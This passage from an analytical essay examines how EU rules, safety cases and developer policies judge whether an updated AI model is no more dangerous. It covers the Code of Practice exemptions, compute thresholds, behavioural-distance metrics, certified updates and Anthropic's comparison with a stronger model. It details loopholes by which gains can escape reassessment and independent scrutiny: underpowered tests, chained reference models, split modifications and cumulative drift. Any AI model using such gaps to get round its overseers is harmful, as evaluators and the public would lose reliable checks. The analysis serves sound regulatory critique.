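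The two statements seem to conflict, and timing explains only part of the difference. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so AI may have helped more with the later ones. But the October report was about Argon, which was one of the four.

A better explanation is that the statements make different comparisons. Kavukcuoglu may have meant that the models would have been much worse without AI, whereas the report is about whether progress was faster than before. Both can be true if AI had already been helping for some time, or if its growing help made up for a slowdown elsewhere. The term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion because, according to IT之家, Anthropic uses it for AI that can develop its successor entirely on its own, which is far more than Kavukcuoglu described.

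Faster releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because a company can turn one advance into several products of different sizes. The October report is better evidence about the pace of progress because it compares capability over time, while the interview's phrase "a major factor" could mean almost any amount. The interview is still a good reason not to conclude from the report that AI contributed little. Index scores for the three later Gemini 4 models would help, but they would count for less than three independent measurements, because models released within five weeks of each other probably share much of their research and training.

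## What regulators and safety cases accept as evidence

The European Union's rules for advanced AI models require a developer to show that the finished model's risks are acceptable, whatever produced them, but not to prove that a change had no effect. The effect of a change matters mainly later, when the developer wants to release an updated model without repeating the full risk assessment.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out how developers can meet them. The Code is voluntary, and signing it does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the law. A developer that signs agrees to release a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, partly because its tests may not have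 brought out everything the model can do, so doubt before release counts against the developer.

After release, the developer must reassess the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds. The Code's examples include material changes in capability through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full reassessment before offering the changed model. It must also reassess its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Developers run lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of time or training, to find out whether there are grounds to reassess sooner. If those tests are too weak to detect a gain, the developer may not realise that it needs to reassess.

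### When a model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer judges this separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code came out, or it has passed the full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
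2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must meet three more:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
2. Its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
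3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased.

For a model that qualifies, the developer does not have to use independent external evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly reassessments that its most capable models otherwise need. The developer must still carry out its own full assessment before release and justify the exemption to the AI Office. The exemption mostly removes outside scrutiny, which is a real loss when much of the evidence is confidential.

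The condition on scores compares two models and does not require an explanation of why they score alike. The third condition does concern causes, since the developer must not know of any difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk. If the invented developer had added a collection of exploits to its fine-tuning data, it would fail this condition even if the scores had not changed. A developer with poor records knows of fewer differences, which makes the condition easier to meet. Samwald and colleagues partly guard against that by requiring a safety margin wide enough to allow for missing information.

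### How strict the comparison is

The Code has a general standard for tests called internal validity, which means that results are as accurate as possible and free of flaws in method. A developer might show this by using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance and power, controlling for confounders, repeating tests under different conditions, and keeping test questions out of the training data. The Code lists these as examples, so a developer could leave some out. The standard seems to cover the lightweight benchmarks too, because developers must run them under the same part of the Code as their other evaluations.

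The condition on scores has no numerical margin, and the phrase "negligible margin of error" is ambiguous. If it means that a gain is acceptable whenever it falls within the measurement error, weak tests pass more easily. With 200 separate tasks per model, the invented developer's six-point gain is inside the 95% margin of error, which is 8.6 points. If it means that the measurement error itself must be tiny, the developer needs a very large test. At a success rate of 25%, getting the error down to one point takes

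*1.96² × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.01² ≈ 14,400 tasks per model.*

The stricter reading fits the wording better, but few tests of dangerous skills are large enough to meet it. An equivalence margin agreed in advance would settle which reading applies.

Taken literally, the rule that no score may be higher is also very hard to satisfy. If two models are equally capable, the new one has roughly a 50% chance of scoring higher on any given benchmark, and only about a 0.1% chance of scoring no higher on any of ten independent benchmarks. Developers will therefore usually need the exception for minor gains, and they initially judge which gains are minor. The rule is too easy to satisfy on a benchmark where the reference model already scores 100%, since no successor can score higher.

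### When a modified model counts as new

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* cover who is responsible under EU law when a company modifies a model that someone else developed. The company takes on a provider's duties only after "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", as quoted by the news outlet PYMNTS.

The Commission uses computing power as a proxy for significant change to a model. According to the law firm Freshfields, it assumes such a change if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A modifier that cannot estimate the original figure uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says the threshold is indicative and applies only to downstream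 companies. When the original developer modifies its own model, the result is part of the same model's lifecycle. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says few modifications are likely to reach the threshold at present.

Computing power is fairly easy to measure but doesn't reliably indicate the size of an effect. Shao and colleagues' training on random rewards was far below the one-third threshold, yet it raised a model's MATH-500 score by 21 points. A similar gain on exploits would make a dangerous skill much easier to use, even if the training only elicited a skill the model already had.

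#### Measuring the change in behaviour

A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for something better. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed. Their preferred method gives the original and modified models a level in each of four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences, ignoring their signs:

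*distance = |change 1| + |change 2| + |change 3| + |change 4|.*

A model that improves by 0.1 in each of the four domains has a distance of 0.4, and so does a model that improves by 0.4 in one domain and stays the same in the others. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using only the largest change, which would be 0.1 for the first model and 0.4 for the second. That seems more useful for safety, where a large jump in one skill usually matters more than small gains everywhere. But measuring four broad domains could easily miss a jump in a skill as narrow as writing exploits. The researchers accept that their method is unsuitable for detecting improvement on a few specific tasks.

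For narrower changes, they suggest comparing the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. The measure, called CAPA, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

*CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).*

Suppose each question has four options and both models give the right answer an average probability of 70%. Two unrelated models would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 52% of the time. If the observed agreement is 88%, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.75. CAPA could be used to detect cases where two models with equal scores solve different questions.

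CAPA also falls when a model spreads its probability over several answers. If a model gives the right answer 70% probability and each of three wrong answers 10% on every question, its observed agreement with an identical copy is 52%. Chance agreement at that accuracy is also 52%, so its CAPA is zero. A regulator would therefore have to compare the CAPA between the modified and original models with the CAPA between the original and an identical copy.

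Both methods need a threshold, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers. They also list proxies that are easier to measure, including the cost of the modification, the computing power it uses, and the amount and variety of its data. Before relying on these proxies, researchers would have to modify many models in different ways and check whether the proxies predict the change in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count new scaffolds and tools as changes to the model, whereas under the Code a new tool can be a reason to reassess the model.

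Ideally, a developer would know before fine-tuning how much the model's behaviour could change. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for using the amount of fine-tuning to bound that change, and doubted that anyone would develop one soon.

### Certifying an update in advance

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, offer a partial answer. They limit where the weights can go, and leave the amount of training open:

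1. Give each weight an interval around its current value.
2. Work through the network layer by layer to calculate the highest and lowest outputs that any weights within those intervals could produce.
3. Make the intervals as wide as possible while keeping the worst-case accuracy on an earlier task above a chosen minimum.
4. Train on any new data, and move any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest end.

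The minimum then holds whatever the new data or training method. Since the calculation uses a finite set of test examples, the certificate needs some allowance for sampling error. For 95% confidence with N examples, the allowance is

*√(ln 20 / 2N),*

or 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples.

This certifies that a model keeps an old skill, not that it gains no new one. The models were also small or mostly frozen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a small network that recognises handwritten digits and the final part of an image classifier. For language models, they certified only a linear layer that used the frozen model's output to detect hate speech or classify sentiment.

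Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the method and 16 seconds without it. The extra time would be acceptable, but the calculated bounds become looser in deeper and wider networks. Keeping the guarantee may require the early layers to stay almost fixed, so a large model might learn very little from the update.

In principle, a developer could certify a maximum exploit score in the same way. But the calculation would have to cover long sequences of actions instead of a single label, and the result would apply only to tasks like those in the test. The intervals might also have to be extremely narrow, since training only 13 parameters raised a Qwen model's average score on six maths tests by about ten points. So the Joint Research Centre study's scepticism still seems right for fine-tuning whole language models.

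### Arguing from one version to the next

Without such a certificate, a developer has to argue from tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and provides templates for such arguments. One template is for marginal claims, in which a developer argues that a system is at least as safe as a comparator, such as the previous version. Another type of claim is that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Both differ from the claim that an intervention had no effect.

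| Claim | Comparison | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The new version is no more dangerous | The previous version | An increase in risk larger than the margin |
| The model cannot do serious harm | A fixed level of capability | One convincing demonstration of the capability |
| The change had no effect | The same model without the change | A difference between the two |

A marginal claim can be true when the no-effect claim is false. Suppose the invented developer's old and new models both solve 24% of the exploit tasks, but the new one would have solved only 18% without the fine-tuning. The new model is no better at exploits than the old one, but the fine-tuning added six percentage points. The reverse can also happen, if other changes make the new model more capable and the fine-tuning adds nothing.

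A marginal claim relies on the comparator being safe. If the old version could already help someone build a weapon, a new version that is no more dangerous could still do so. A claim of inability doesn't depend on a comparator, but it needs much stronger elicitation because the developer has to show that even a skilled and determined user could not bring out the capability. For a marginal claim, the developer can test both versions in the same way, although equally weak elicitation may miss a real difference between them.

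Lee and colleagues found that marginal claims often lack numerical thresholds or evidence of how safe the comparator is. Their own template for marginal claims requires the difference to stay below a margin with a stated level of confidence, but their template for continual updates includes an argument that there is "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version. A developer can support that argument simply by running a small test, so it would be safer to require a margin there too.

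Their case study shows why the size of the margin matters. A government tested an AI system as a replacement for one of two people who review bids for contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency was 2.8% when a human worked with the AI and 3.0% when two humans did the review. Lee and colleagues treat 2.8% as the difference and compare it with their 5% margin, but the difference is −0.2 points. The claim still passes. If each bid counts as consistent or inconsistent, the upper limit on the increase is roughly 2.6 points at 95% confidence. But a five-point margin would have let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%, which few people would call "no worse".

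### Comparing an update with a stronger model

Anthropic used a comparison of this kind for Claude Opus 4.8, which it released in May 2026. Under its safety policy, the company must publish a new risk analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. According to its system card, Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on nearly all capability tests and, without safeguards, somewhat better on most cyber tests. But it was still substantially behind Claude Mythos Preview at cyber tasks and weaker overall, so Anthropic concluded that it did not advance the capability frontier.

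That conclusion does not depend on what caused either model's capabilities. Even if one dataset had taught Opus 4.8 everything it knew about exploits, the model would still be behind Mythos Preview. The developer needs good tests of both models, but does not need to know how different training would have changed them.

The comparison doesn't account for who can use each model. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release, whereas Opus 4.8 was meant for general access. A less capable model can pose a greater risk if many more people can use it. Anthropic takes this into account when assessing the risk that a misaligned model causes harm on its own, and separately considers the extra ways this could happen once a model is widely available. The comparison also has to hold for each dangerous skill, since a model that is weaker overall may be stronger at one of them.

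Because Mythos Preview is exceptionally capable, Anthropic could also improve its generally available models considerably before any of them became significantly more capable than it. A rule that compares each model with its direct predecessor would detect those improvements sooner, but it also has a weakness.

### How small changes add up

Suppose the invented developer's margin is five points, and each update adds two points to an exploit score that starts at 24%. With enough tasks, every update passes a comparison with the version before it. After ten updates,

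*24 + 10 × 2 = 44%.*

The score has nearly doubled without a failed test. If the developer had compared every version with the original, the third update would have exceeded the margin. The score can drift faster if the rule requires only that the difference not be statistically significant. Gains of four points would usually go undetected in tests with 200 separate tasks per model, and five such gains would be enough to reach 44%.

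The EU Code seems to allow a developer to use each version of a model as the reference model for the next. A version that qualifies as similarly safe can become a reference model itself because it still goes through the developer's full risk assessment and the AI Office still receives a report. Since the developer may disregard minor gains each time, the latest model could end up far more capable than the first.

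The full assessment should limit this, because the developer has to compare each model with fixed levels of risk as well as with its reference model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives one such level for hacking, which a model reaches if it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Small updates to a model don't change that level, but the developer can change it. For example, Anthropic reworded its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons between two recent versions of its policy. It regards the change as a clarification and believes that its earlier arguments would still hold.

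If a reference model loses its status, the Code also gives the developer six months to find another or meet the full requirements. But independent evaluators might not test any model in the chain after the first. The AI Office could address this by requiring developers to compare each update with the last model that independent evaluators tested.

Anthropic's rule is better protected against drift because it compares new models with ones whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed. If Anthropic releases several small updates without such an analysis, the comparison models stay the same and the gains accumulate until they become significant. The policy does not define how large a gain is "significant", so the developer still has some discretion.

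Companies that modify other developers' models could also stay below the Commission's threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. If three companies in turn each use 20%, the total is 60%, but no single modification exceeds the threshold. The distance that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose would help, because successive updates in the same direction add up exactly. Two such updates of 0.4 each would put the final model 0.8 away from the original. If the second update reversed the first, the final distance would be zero, so measuring from the original model is better than adding up the steps.

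Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid drift by keeping every new set of intervals inside the earlier ones. The original guarantee therefore still holds after any number of updates, but each update further limits what the model can learn.
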